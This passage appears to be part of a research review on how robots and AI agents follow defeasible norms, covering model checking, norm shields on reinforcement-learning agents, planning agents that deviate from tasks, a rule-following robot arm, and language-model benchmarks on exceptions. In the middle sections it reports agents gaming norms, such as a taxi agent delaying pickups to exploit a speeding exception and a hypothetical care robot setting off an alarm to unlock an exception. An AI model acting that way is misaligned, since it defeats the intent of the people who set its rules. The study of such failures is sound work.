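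HERA can apply different moral principles, such as a utilitarian or a Kantian one. The utilitarian principle permits only actions with the highest total value, while the Kantian principle rules out actions that use somebody merely as a means. If noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television, the utilitarian agent switches on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian agent doesn't, but it would if the parent were wrapping the children's presents, because the children would then benefit from the goal. The Kantian test only rules actions out, so JUNO chooses among the remaining actions by their utility. On a quiet evening, for example, the test permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house.

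#### Model checking

Users may want to edit these values themselves, for example when they change their minds about screen time. Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether an edit has made the house unsafe in a fire. Dennis and colleagues use model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a system and tests whether a given property holds in all of them. Their property is

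□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate)),

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B means that the agent believes something and D that it attempts an action. The checker let the guards be true or false in every combination and sequence, and it proved the property for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. If an edit broke the property, the checker would return a sequence of events in which the agent failed to evacuate, so the user could see what had gone wrong.

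This is a much stronger guarantee than a test on sample dialogues provides, because it covers every sequence of contexts in the model. It doesn't show that the agent will detect a fire, that the evacuation will start within any fixed time, or that the evacuation will succeed.

#### Contexts that overlap

Several guards can be true at once, and JUNO applies their updates one after another. If two updates gave different values to the same thing, the later one would overwrite the earlier one, and the agent's values would depend on their order. Dennis and colleagues therefore require that whenever two guards can be true together, their updates agree on everything they both set.

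Suppose the care robot used this method. One guard, "the alarm is sounding", sets the value of the resident's privacy to 0. Another, "a nurse is washing the resident", sets it to 50. Both can be true at once, so the requirement excludes this pair of updates. The designer could narrow the second guard to "a nurse is washing the resident and no alarm is sounding", but this writes the exception into the condition, which default rules were meant to avoid. With twenty contexts, the designer would have 190 pairs to check.

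The requirement usefully makes designers find such disagreements before the agent runs, but it provides no way to resolve them. In the general definition of their framework, Dennis and colleagues refer to a strategy for resolving conflicts between contexts, but they don't specify one and leave it to further work. Their smart home does evacuate if a fire breaks out while a parent is wrapping presents. In that case, though, the two contexts don't assign different values to the same thing, so the agent can compare the totals.

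### Who may change a norm

SocialBot avoids most questions about who has the authority to set norms, because it consults only the norms of the person whose information is involved. For example, Karli's husband cannot give himself access to her records. But in a care home, residents, relatives, nurses and regulators may all set norms about the same door, and neither of the Olson calculi can combine norms from several people.

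Maranhão and colleagues list three legal principles for resolving such conflicts: *lex superior* (the higher authority prevails), *lex posterior* (the later rule prevails) and *lex specialis* (the more specific rule prevails). *Lex superior* outranks the other two, but nothing settles a conflict between *lex posterior* and *lex specialis*. In their example, an older rule lets electricity companies use the margins of roads for power lines, and a newer one lets the private operator of a federal road exploit its margins commercially. If the operator charges the electricity company a fee, *lex posterior* favours the operator and *lex specialis* arguably favours the company. It is unclear which rule is more specific, because one concerns a particular kind of user and the other a particular kind of road.

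A designer can also limit who may amend which rules. With the meta-rules of temporal defeasible logic, for example, a resident's consent could repeal r1 for her own door only. That logic also allows rules that nobody can modify, and r2 might be one. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) changes only the priorities between rules, because people who apply the law usually can't rewrite its rules but have some control over how to use them. A home could similarly let its nurses decide whether smoke outranks washing without letting them delete the rule about falls.

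Some amendments should be invalid because of their effects. *Governing Governance* (2017) develops a formal framework for judging whether a rule change is itself legal, with conditions such as a ban on criminalising people for acts that were innocent at the time. Without a similar condition, staff who wanted to blame the robot for an incident could retroactively annul its permission to enter. The home could also use model checking to reject any edit after which the agent would no longer evacuate in a fire. But somebody has to choose which properties to protect. Dennis and colleagues ask whose values an encoding captures, who has no say in it, and when society's values should take precedence over a user's, but they say that their methods do not answer these questions.

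A person's latest instruction is usually the best evidence of what she wants now. It is weaker evidence that she wants to cancel everything that conflicts with it, because people forget the exceptions they have made. The last speaker may also be lying, or may be somebody else using her account. In 2024, Olson and colleagues left reliability and ambiguity to future work. An operator who inserts a rule during a robot's run can make the same mistakes as Karli.

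An agent that keeps every instruction can at least check which earlier instructions a new one would defeat before accepting it. When Karli repeats that it must not share her medical records, the agent could ask whether she means to include her children and the paramedics. Until she answers, it should follow whichever reading would do less harm if wrong. That probably means withholding the records from her children, but any paramedics who arrive should get them.

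## Robots and learning agents that check obligations as they act

When a fact or a norm changes, the care robot behaves differently only if the change affects its choice of the next movement. Most robots and agents that follow norms make this connection by repeating a loop:

1. **Sense.** The robot reads its camera, its microphone and the alarm.
2. **Ground.** It turns the readings into the true-or-false statements that its rules mention, such as "the door is closed".
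3. **Derive.** It applies its rules to those statements and finds out which obligations are in force.
4. **Test.** It compares its possible actions with those obligations.
5. **Act.** It takes one short step and starts again.

The robot rederives its duties on every pass, so the duty to enter lapses at t2(b) without any instruction to drop it. But its sensors do not show past events, so the designer has to keep a record of promises, visits and breaches and add it to the facts on each pass.

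Checking a command against an obligation is hard because an obligation usually concerns a result, such as not being in the room, whereas the motors take commands such as "forward 20 centimetres". The robot therefore has to predict where a command will lead. Designers have put the check in three places: in a filter on the actions of an agent that has already learned its job, in the learning itself, and in the search for a plan.

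### A filter on a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in the long run. The result is a policy, which selects an action in each state. A policy is usually a large collection of numbers, so nobody can find and change a particular rule in it, such as one about closed doors.

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues left the trained agent's policy unchanged and added a normative supervisor, a program that uses defeasible deontic logic to determine which requirements are in force. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes the design as a shield. The supervisor receives the agent's observations and determines which actions are legal, and the agent picks the legal action it values most. A care robot trained to collect laundry would value going through the door most, but at t0 the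 supervisor would rule that out and the robot would take its next most valued legal action.

The rules and the policy are separate, so the staff can change a norm without retraining the robot. A corrected fact also takes effect on the next pass. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, put the theorem prover inside the agent's control loop so that the agent could comply with ethical rules and otherwise keep its learned behaviour. They also wanted the agent to cope with changing values, apparently contradictory requirements, and situations in which full compliance is impossible.

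Alcaraz has two objections to the filter. First, it checks only whether an action is legal now, and a legal action can make a later violation unavoidable. No rule stops the care robot from going to the far end of the building at 8:50, but if it goes there it cannot bring the medicine by nine. Second, in some states every action is illegal. The agent then has to choose an illegal one, and it has learned in training how much reward each action brings but not how many violations will follow.

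Both objections are reasons to introduce the norms earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor during training to help decide which acts to punish, a choice that designers had mostly made without a general method. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent learns to minimise its penalties for violations. Its case studies include exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations that depend on time.

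### Learning reasons from a judge

Somebody has to write the supervisor's rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) instead presents an agent that starts without any rules and learns them from criticism. The agent must deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated grid. People also use the bridge, and the agent may push them into the river if it bumps into them. Others fall in from the shore and will drown unless the agent pulls them out.

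The agent's rules are defaults in Horty's sense, and it reapplies them at every step. The simulator supplies the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water". The agent checks whether any single action would satisfy all its duties, and if none would, it adds that to the facts. It then works out which sets of defaults are stable and adopts one. If the set contains a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a policy trained for that task takes over. If it contains only constraints, the agent carries on with its delivery while a shield blocks actions that would violate them.

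After the agent acts, a "moral judge" may object, naming the duty the agent should have followed and the fact that was the reason for that duty. The agent adds the corresponding default and ranks it above all the defaults it had just relied on. Dargasz used a program as the judge in the experiments, but a person could also be the judge, since people often criticise each other by giving reasons.

Until the judge has supplied a priority, two conflicting duties give two stable sets, and the agent picks one at random. Dargasz made the choice random to avoid paralysis, but in the printed algorithm the agent picks again at every step, so it could set off on a rescue, turn back to its delivery a moment later, and then set off on the rescue again.

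Dargasz trained the delivery policy and the rescue policy for 3,000 episodes each, trained a third network to predict collisions, and then had the judge give feedback for 100 episodes. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the agent always delivered its package. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent performed the rescue in each. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and its duties also conflicted in 44 episodes.

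The judge had taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, so those 44 collisions count as exceptions rather than violations. Ross would have questioned the ranking, since he put not injuring people above helping them. Dargasz defends it by assuming that the judge cannot estimate how long the person in the water will stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push somebody in. If the judge could estimate either one well, the ranking could easily be wrong.

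The agent responds well when facts change in the middle of a task. As soon as somebody falls into the water, that fact appears among the agent's premises and it switches to its rescue policy. When nobody is left in the water, it returns to its delivery. The simulator always supplies correct facts, though, so these experiments do not test what happens when the agent misperceives something.

Another experiment suggests that a change of norms is more troublesome. Dargasz trained a delivery policy without the shield in a world with two bridges, one of them blocked by a person who never moves. The policy learned to take the blocked bridge because that route was shorter. When Dargasz switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to step onto that bridge and the shield kept stopping it. The agent made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes, although the other bridge was free. Dargasz reports that Neufeld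 and colleagues had the same difficulty with their supervisor. If the designer knows the constraints in advance, the obvious remedy is to train with the shield on. This doesn't help when staff add a constraint after training, because the shield can block the robot's usual route without teaching it another.

The agent and the judge also applied different versions of the duties. The agent had learned "do not push anyone off the bridge" from a penalty for pushing people, so it walked onto an occupied bridge and merely avoided a collision. The judge's rules counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a breach. They also required the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it rescued whoever was nearest. In one illustrated case, it knocked a second person into the river on its way to the first, then pulled out the second person before going on.

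The judge therefore kept objecting to an agent whose reasoning was correct. These objections may do some damage, because the update treats every objection as feedback about reasons. If the agent was acting on two compatible duties and the judge disliked how it carried out one of them, the agent would rank that duty above the other, which nobody intended.

### Learning to expect violations

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, does its legal reasoning during training. Whenever the agent reaches a new state, a program extracts the facts, and models of the people with an interest in the agent's conduct turn them into arguments about whether each norm applies. The program then uses formal argumentation to determine which norms apply and sends the agent a signal of −1 for each one it has violated.

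In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road, where a norm forbids stopping. The taxi company's model includes the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which is an exception to the norm. The police model includes the counterargument that there are free parking spaces nearby. This defeats the exception, so the norm applies and the taxi has violated it.

The agent learns two numbers for every action in every state, the reward it can expect and the violations it can expect. When it has to act, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest reward among them. Suppose a customer is waiting beside the road, with parking nearby and a speed limit of 50 km/h:

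| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop here | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h. This method partly answers both objections to the filter. The expected violations include later ones, so the agent can avoid a permitted action that would lead to them. If every action breaks a norm, the agent can choose the one that breaks the fewest.

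Alcaraz tested the system in a ten-by-ten grid, where two million training steps took about ten minutes. The trained agent scored 77, and the best possible score without a violation was 79. In a second version, the agent reached the best possible score of 140.5 without any violations.

However, it did so by learning to put off collecting the customer until evening, when it could legally drive fast. The norms in the grid forbid speeding, except for a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, because it then counts as running late. In the second version, the agent loses nothing by waiting before it picks up a passenger. Alcaraz calls this strategy norm avoidance, and a later chapter of the thesis proposes ways to reduce it.

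Defeasible norms are especially exposed to this problem, because a learning agent may earn more reward by waiting for an exception's condition or bringing it about. A care robot rewarded for collecting laundry quickly might learn to linger outside closed doors in case an alarm sounded. If it could set off the alarm itself, for example by bumping into the wall, it might learn to do that. Checking the robot's inferences won't reveal the trick, since r2 does defeat r1 once the robot has inferred a fall. The designer has to look at the robot's behaviour over time, or write the exception so that it excludes emergencies the robot causes.

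After training, the designer can remove the stakeholders' models from the robot, which keeps the taxi company's arguments private. If there is an accident, investigators can reconnect the models to find out which norms applied. Without the models, the agent doesn't derive its obligations as it acts, so it can react to a changed fact only if its state description includes that fact and its training covered similar states. In the first version of the grid, the agent lost its two points because it could not tell when morning was about to end.

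An operator can mark a norm as in force or defeated, regardless of the result the stakeholders' models would give. This works because the agent encounters such interventions during training. In a third version of the grid, Alcaraz enforced the speed limit at random, with a probability of 10%, even when an exception applied, and the agent learned to slow down. But nobody can add a new norm after training, because none of the numbers the agent has learned correspond to it. If the home wanted a rule about physiotherapy sessions, it would have to retrain the robot.

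Alcaraz also tried a more lenient agent, which ignores small differences in expected violations. With a tolerance of one violation, it took a short cut over the pavement that the strict agent avoided, and earned more. Such an agent treats a norm as something it may break, up to a set limit, if doing so earns more.

### Repairing a plan

An agent that plans ahead can test a sequence of actions against its duties before acting. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that deviate from an assigned task on moral grounds. The agent can repair its task list while carrying it out, whereas a filter such as Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" (2009) only vetoes actions.

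Their test is a simulated search and rescue. A user sends a vehicle to fetch one particular victim from a grid with four other victims and five hazardous zones. Each victim has a deadline, after which the vehicle can no longer save them, and the agent is under a norm to keep out of the hazardous zones. If one of the other victims comes within five squares, the agent may add a rescue to its list.

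Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five agents on the same 1,000 random grids. The *amoral* agent fetches the assigned victim and ignores the norm. The *utilitarian* agent makes a detour whenever it expects a better overall outcome. The *deontic* agent obeys the norm and makes no detours. A fourth agent combines the norm with the utilitarian agent's detours. The *dutiful* agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

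In the condition where crossing a hazardous square took no extra time, the agent with the norm and unrestricted detours completed 50.7% of its assigned rescues, and the dutiful agent completed 81.1%. The dutiful agent rescued more people overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.36. Neither agent entered a hazardous zone. The dutiful agent's check would also suit the care robot when the alarm interrupts its trip with the medicine. But if the care robot can't do both, it should respond to the fall rather than keep its promise, whereas the dutiful agent always keeps its commitment to the assigned victim.

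The amoral agent completed all of its assigned rescues in this condition, while the deontic and dutiful agents missed almost a fifth of theirs because they kept the norm. The five zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, and many of the victims these two agents failed to save may have been inside one. A ban on entering dangerous ground needs an exception for saving a life, but these agents have none because their norm is a preference between states, not a default rule that a stronger rule could defeat.

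When crossing a hazardous square also took five extra units of time, the amoral agent did worse than the deontic one, completing 72.6% of its assigned rescues against 81.3%. In that condition, following the norm also led to better routes. A designer who tested only there might conclude that the norm doesn't reduce performance.

The facts in this simulation change when a victim comes within range or a deadline gets closer. The agent considers a detour whenever its next task is a movement and it has room for another passenger, so it can respond promptly. But the dutiful agent makes at most one detour per mission, and would pass by a third victim even if it had time to save them. The agents only have to decide what to do about the victims they find. They never have to withdraw a belief, because nothing in the simulation gives them a false one.

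### A robot arm under defeasible rules

Traffic law is an obvious use for defeasible rules because it has many exceptions and rules that take precedence over others. Bhuiyan, Governatori and others applied defeasible deontic logic to it in *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024). Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues say in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) that this work covers vehicles in simulation. A rule about overtaking can mention "the car ahead", but the vehicle has to find that car in a camera image before it can apply the rule.

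Waldner and colleagues measured how much goes wrong at this point. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of three cells by three, from one outer cell to the opposite one. The direct route leads through the centre cell, and the rules about the centre depend on a coloured sign:

- The cube must stay out of the centre.
- If the sign is yellow, the cube must first go to a yellow cell, as if to a checkpoint.
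- When the cube gets there, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far, and red if it hasn't.
- A green sign permits the cube to enter the centre. This rule has priority over the ban.
- A red sign stops the arm.
- If the cube is in the centre illegally, it must leave. This is a ⊗ chain like the one that obliges the care robot to leave a room it should not have entered.

The rule for the red sign deliberately creates a conflict. It obliges the cube to be in the centre, which contradicts the ban, and neither has priority. A further rule forbids the arm to move whenever it is permitted both to have the cube in the centre and to have it elsewhere. Without that rule, an agent could treat the conflict as freedom to choose. "Permitted" must mean something narrower than weak permission here, because the arm does move under a green sign, where both positions are weakly permitted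 since nothing obliges the cube to be in the centre or out of it.

The arm goes through the whole loop before each push. It receives a camera image and the positions of its own joints, but not the cube's position. Its world model is a neural network that predicts the result of a push, and small networks called probes read the cube's position and the colour of the sign from the model's internal states. The logic determines what is illegal. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row, and cuts off each branch in which the probes place the cube somewhere illegal. The arm carries out only the first push of the chosen plan, then plans again.

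Waldner and colleagues ran 400 episodes with each of three agents. The first follows the rules as described, and the second ignores them. The third treats each violation as a penalty and accepts it if doing so brings the cube more than 6.7 centimetres closer to the goal. They also ran a version of the rule-following agent that received the true positions from the simulator, to find out how much of the disobedience came from perception errors.

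The rule-following agent obeyed in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as the agent without rules. It reached the goal in 66.2%, compared with 99.8% for the agent without rules and 95.8% for the agent penalised for violations. Its success rate is low largely because the sign turns red if the cube slips into the centre before reaching the checkpoint. The arm is then forbidden to move again, which ends the attempt.

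The rule-following arm evidently used the exception when the sign was green, and it adjusted when the sign changed during the task. When the cube was outside the centre and could have gone in, the arm moved it in on 57 of 766 occasions (7.4%) under the ban and on 223 of 417 (53.5%) under a green sign. An arm that always avoided the centre would also have obeyed the ban, but it would not have moved the cube in under a green sign. The agent without rules showed the opposite pattern, moving the cube in on 72.7% of such occasions under the ban and 35.6% under a green sign.

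#### When the facts are wrong

With the true positions, obedience rose to 93%. The rules and planner were the same, so the 28.3-percentage-point difference came from relying on learned perception.

The grid's dimensions help to explain why the disadvantage is so large. The cells are 13.3 centimetres wide and the cube is 9 centimetres wide, so a cube in the middle of its cell has just over 2 centimetres of clearance on each side. The combined error of the world model and the probes was 3.1 centimetres on average. In the worst 10% of pushes it was at least 6.7 centimetres, half a cell, and in the worst 1% it was at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell. The logic could therefore approve a push that was predicted to leave the cube in a legal cell but would actually leave it partly or wholly in the centre.

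The errors also created duties where there had been no breach. The arm derived the duty to leave the centre 129 times, but the cube was there illegally in only 61 of these cases. In the other 68, the arm had misjudged the cube's position and was repairing a violation it had not committed. A measure of obedience does not count these mistakes, because leaving a cell the cube was never in breaks no rule. A care robot that made the equivalent mistake would leave the resident it had come to help.

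Waldner and colleagues reduced the problem with a safety margin, making the planner treat the cube as larger than it is so that a push counted as legal only if it kept some distance from the centre. With a margin of 4 centimetres, obedience rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often, presumably because fewer slips turned the sign red. The margin can't grow much, because the cube has only 4.3 centimetres to spare between the centre cell and the outer edge of the grid, which another rule forbids it to cross. A margin of this size also doesn't cover the rare errors of 19 centimetres. For those, they suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches a range to each estimate, but they have not tried it.

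A margin works here because the mistakes are small distances in a known direction of danger. The care robot's mistake at t2(a) is not a matter of distance, because a fall alarm is either true or false. The robot can be more cautious about a doubtful alarm only by going in on less evidence, and then it will disturb more residents who are fine.

#### A new rule in the middle of a run

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule while the arm was working. The rule made it obligatory to return the cube to its starting cell when the sign was white. They added it at the third time step, when they also forced the sign to white.

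At that moment the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 episodes. In 112 of these, it had been there legally under a green sign until the sign changed. In the other 40, it was already in breach or had only just entered. By the next time step, the arm had pushed the cube back into a legal cell in 114 of the 152 cases, and in 329 of the 400 episodes the cube eventually returned to its starting cell. The arm needed no retraining, because the planner looks for new actions under whatever rules are in force. Alcaraz's taxi relies only on its learned numbers, so it could not have followed a rule that was absent from its training.

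The 112 cubes show a difficulty with rule changes that apply only from the moment they are made. Their entry into the centre is still recorded as legal, but staying there became a breach as soon as the sign changed. The arm could not have complied in time, because it needs at least one push to get a cube out. A ⊗ chain correctly instructs the arm to move the cube out, but only as a response to a violation. If the log is used to assign blame, it should distinguish these cubes from the ones that entered illegally. A rule that allowed a short period for leaving would do that.

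#### Four readings of one rule

"The cube must stay out of the centre cell" looks like a rule that leaves nothing to interpret. But a program that checks it has to know what counts as the cube and when to look. The cube could mean the whole object or just its midpoint. The program could check the whole path of a push or only the positions where the cube comes to rest, which are the only ones the planner sees. Waldner and colleagues took the episodes they had already run and scored them again under each combination, for this rule alone:

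| What must stay out, and when | No rules | Violations priced | Rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The first row is the reading used in the main experiment. Its 65.5% differs from the 64.7% above because the lower figure covers all the rules. Obedience rises from 65.5% to 97.8%, although the arm's actions in each episode are the same under every reading. Most of the rise comes from testing the cube's midpoint instead of the whole cube. A cube in the middle of a neighbouring cell breaks the strict rule if it slides a little over 2 centimetres towards the centre, but its midpoint has to travel more than 6 centimetres to cross the line. Perception errors are usually smaller than this second distance,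 so most of them don't break the rule under the lenient reading.

The rule-following agent does best under all four readings, so the conclusion that the rules affect its behaviour holds whichever reading is used. But an inspector who required 90% obedience would approve the arm under two of the readings and reject it under the other two. The scores also understate the practical effect of changing the reading, since an arm that had to keep only the cube's midpoint out of the centre would plan tighter routes and let the cube overlap the centre more often.

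Dargasz's agent and its judge had the same kind of disagreement about what it means not to push somebody off a bridge. In both cases the two sides accepted the rule, and its logical form did not help decide between their readings. Waldner and colleagues conclude that every rule should come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can inspect the engineer's choice. For the care robot's r1, somebody would have to write down whether an arm through the doorway counts as entering, and whether a door open by a hand's breadth counts as closed. The drafters may not have considered such details, in which case the engineer has to ask them or decide for them.

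#### How far the result carries

All of this happened in simulation, and Waldner and colleagues expect a further gap between the simulator and a physical robot. They also prevented the cube from rotating. A real cube turns when an arm pushes it off centre, so the robot would need another probe to read its orientation, and that probe would make errors too.

The sign changed according to where the cube actually was and had been, not what the arm perceived. A real checkpoint would have to rely on its own sensors, so it could stop a robot that had done nothing wrong or give a green light to one that had cut through the centre. The experiment measures errors in the arm's perception but not errors by the authority that grants permission, such as a nurse who wrongly tells the care robot that a resident has agreed to let it in.

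Planning also makes the robot too slow. Deriving the obligations took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push. A resident can get up off the floor in that time. The arm looks again only before the next push, so a robot this slow would often act on facts that were no longer true.

The log is still useful. For each decision it records which rule applied, the facts that made it apply and the verdict. Waldner and colleagues could compare these entries with the true positions to tell whether a failure came from perception or from reasoning, and this is how they found the 68 repairs for violations that never happened. Nobody in a care home has a list of true positions, but staff could check a sample of the robot's entries against what they saw themselves. They would probably want to start with the entries in which the robot classed its own action as a violation.

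## Language models as judges of exceptions

Many current agents run on a language model and have no explicit rules like r1 and r2 that the designer can inspect. The designer writes instructions in ordinary English, and the model reads them with a description of the situation and answers in words. The designer therefore has to test how the agent handles exceptions by changing the description and comparing the answers.

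An agent that reasons defeasibly should change its verdict when someone adds a fact that triggers an exception, keep its verdict when someone adds an irrelevant fact, and restore the original verdict when a further fact defeats the exception. The care robot's instructions, for example, might state in plain English its usual rules about doors, falls and the alarm.

| Description | Correct verdict |
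|---|---|
| The door is closed. | Stay out |
| The door is closed. The fall alarm is sounding. | Enter |
| The door is closed. An engineer serviced the kitchen smoke alarm yesterday. | Stay out |
| The door is closed. The fall alarm is sounding. The staff are testing it. | Stay out |

A model passes only if it gets all four rows right, because one that always answered "stay out" would get three right, as would one that reversed its verdict with every added sentence. The irrelevant fact mentions an alarm to catch a model that merely reacts to the word. The last row requires slightly more than rule-following, because the instructions don't mention alarm tests.

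### Paired cases from a solver

People who write such cases by hand can disagree about the right answers, so *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) uses a solver to generate the answers. In one example, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue. Apprentices may not enter the archive, rescuers may, and the rule for rescuers has priority. The solver concludes that Alice may enter. A program then edits the case and the solver runs again. Removing the emergency makes entry forbidden, and removing the priority leaves the conflict unresolved. Adding an irrelevant fact changes neither the verdict nor the reasons for it.

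These edits closely match the first three rows of the care robot's table. They match the last row less closely, because the ban on Alice returns when the program deletes the emergency, whereas the robot's alarm is still sounding when the staff's test defeats it.

Zhang first trained a small model on different kinds of answer, including proofs and refutations. A proof names the rules that decided the case and the rules they defeated. A refutation explains why a verdict or proof is wrong.

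| Training answers | Verdicts correct | Proofs correct | Refutations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Verdicts | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Verdicts and proofs | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Verdicts, proofs and refutations | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Guessing among the five possible verdicts should score far more than 4%. The untrained model probably failed to produce answers in the required format, and some of the improvement must come from learning that format. The table still shows that a model can give the right verdict every time without being able to identify the rule that was overridden. If a nurse asked a robot using such a model why it had ignored the closed door, its answer would be unreliable.

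Zhang then trained models to compare an original case with an edited one. The model had to name the type of edit (a reordering, an irrelevant addition, a changed fact or a changed priority) and list what had changed in the verdict and the reasoning. In this kind of training, the model produces several answers to each question, and the answers with above-average rewards become more likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the question doesn't change the model.

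An exact-match reward mostly depends on getting the whole record right, and a verdict reward on reporting correctly whether and how the verdict changed. Zhang's own reward uses the relation between the two cases. It gives partial credit for recognising whether the edit made a real difference and subtracts points for getting this wrong. If the edit made no difference, the model also earns credit for leaving the lists of changes empty, and if it did, for filling them in. These are the averages over three training runs of a model with four billion parameters, tested on 240 new pairs:

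| Reward | Type of edit correct | Real difference or not | Verdict change correct | All changes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60.8% | 79.0% | 61.0% | 43.1% |
| Verdict | 54.0% | 70.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% |
| Relation | 59.4% | 78.1% | 74.7% | 44.3% |

With the verdict reward, the model reported changes too often, so it did worse on irrelevant facts. The relation reward improved verdicts just as much, with almost no loss on irrelevant facts. It also wasted fewer questions, since all the answers earned the same reward in 11% of the recorded groups, compared with 44% under exact match.

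A smaller model did much worse. After training with the relation reward, it correctly named the type of edit in 81 of 240 pairs, or 34%, where guessing would give 25%. All 81 were pairs with a real difference, and it named none of the 120 harmless edits correctly. On rule structures absent from training, it scored 26%. Zhang's results show that a reward based on pairs can teach some of the structure of exceptions, but not that the skill carries over to new kinds of case.

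### Models that notice an exception and ignore it

Tests of this kind go back at least to a 2020 dataset by Rudinger and colleagues, in which an added sentence strengthens or weakens an inference, including inferences about social norms. Newer tests use freshly generated cases, which a model cannot have memorised. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented words such as "Kitylu" for the same reason. In each of its 900 conversations, the model receives some default rules, then one fact at a time, and must judge after each fact whether a conclusion still holds. The rules are factual, not moral, but withdrawing a conclusion requires the same reasoning.

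Most of the nine models were much better at accepting support for a conclusion than at abandoning one. In the conversations about default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated a conclusion it had accepted. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer in only 20.3% of cases. A care robot with the same fault would report that the alarm is a reason to go in, but would stay in the corridor.

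A model that is reluctant to change its answers can look competent on a test that contains only irrelevant facts. In a separate set of conversations about categories and subcategories, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, while Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36%.

Reasoning at length before answering can help a model a lot. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate with supporting facts than with defeating ones when it answered directly, but less than one point more accurate when it reasoned first. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, yet its gap was 67 points. Sadhu and colleagues also found that most of the models they retested were less accurate when asked for a fact's effect before the conclusion, although the order of the questions does not change what follows from the rules.

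*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of skills on formal arguments, including predicting which conclusions change after an update and restoring a conclusion that another argument has defeated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 45% of the tasks overall, with its score falling from 57.5% at the simplest levels to 35% at the most complex. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on new tasks from 20.4% to 53.3%, but improved its results on only some other benchmarks.

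Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that language models were not consistently better at reasoning about what is permitted than about what is true, although people are often thought to find the former easier. The models had particular trouble with negation, and the content of an argument affected how well they judged its logic, as it does in people. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that handles exceptions to factual rules will handle exceptions to duties equally well, or the reverse.

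### The word "must"

Designers who write instructions in English probably use "must" and "should" without much thought. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how such words affect whether a model judges a sentence to be "deontic", meaning that it expresses an obligation. They took about 445 everyday sentences, such as one about putting protein powder in a daughter's shake, made versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models to judge each sentence.

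GPT-4o said yes to 2% of the everyday sentences without such a word and 98% of those with one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share rose from 1% to 86%. "Must" also affected the 100 people in a comparison group, but less. On a five-point scale, their average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. (The people's scale apparently started at 1 and GPT-4o's at 0, which accounts for only a small part of the difference.)

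Some of this may not be bias. "I must play with the boy's cars" has the grammar of an obligation, so calling it deontic isn't clearly a mistake. When Park and colleagues asked models whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Other models still answered yes more often when the sentence contained "must".

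Another of their experiments, closer to the care robot's problem, used 110 scenarios in which somebody has an obligation that becomes hard to meet. For example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank, but a family emergency calls them out of town that morning. The models had to decide whether the volunteer still had to keep the promise. Adding "must" changed their answers little, and in no consistent direction. The models may therefore overuse the label "obligation" without treating the obligation as harder to override.

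When given four worked examples and asked to reason, the models on average classed 28% of the everyday sentences with "must" or a similar word as obligations, down from 88%. They still recognised 95% of the sentences about duties that come with a role. All these models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. A designer should still state which instruction has priority rather than rely on "must" to convey it.

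### Translating rules for a solver

A designer can also divide the work, so that the model translates text into rules and facts and a solver derives the obligations. A correct solver derives exactly the obligations that follow from the rules, facts and priorities it is given, does so in the same way every time, and can list the rules it used. But it can't check whether the rules match the original text or whether the facts are true, a problem that also arose with the robot arm's camera.

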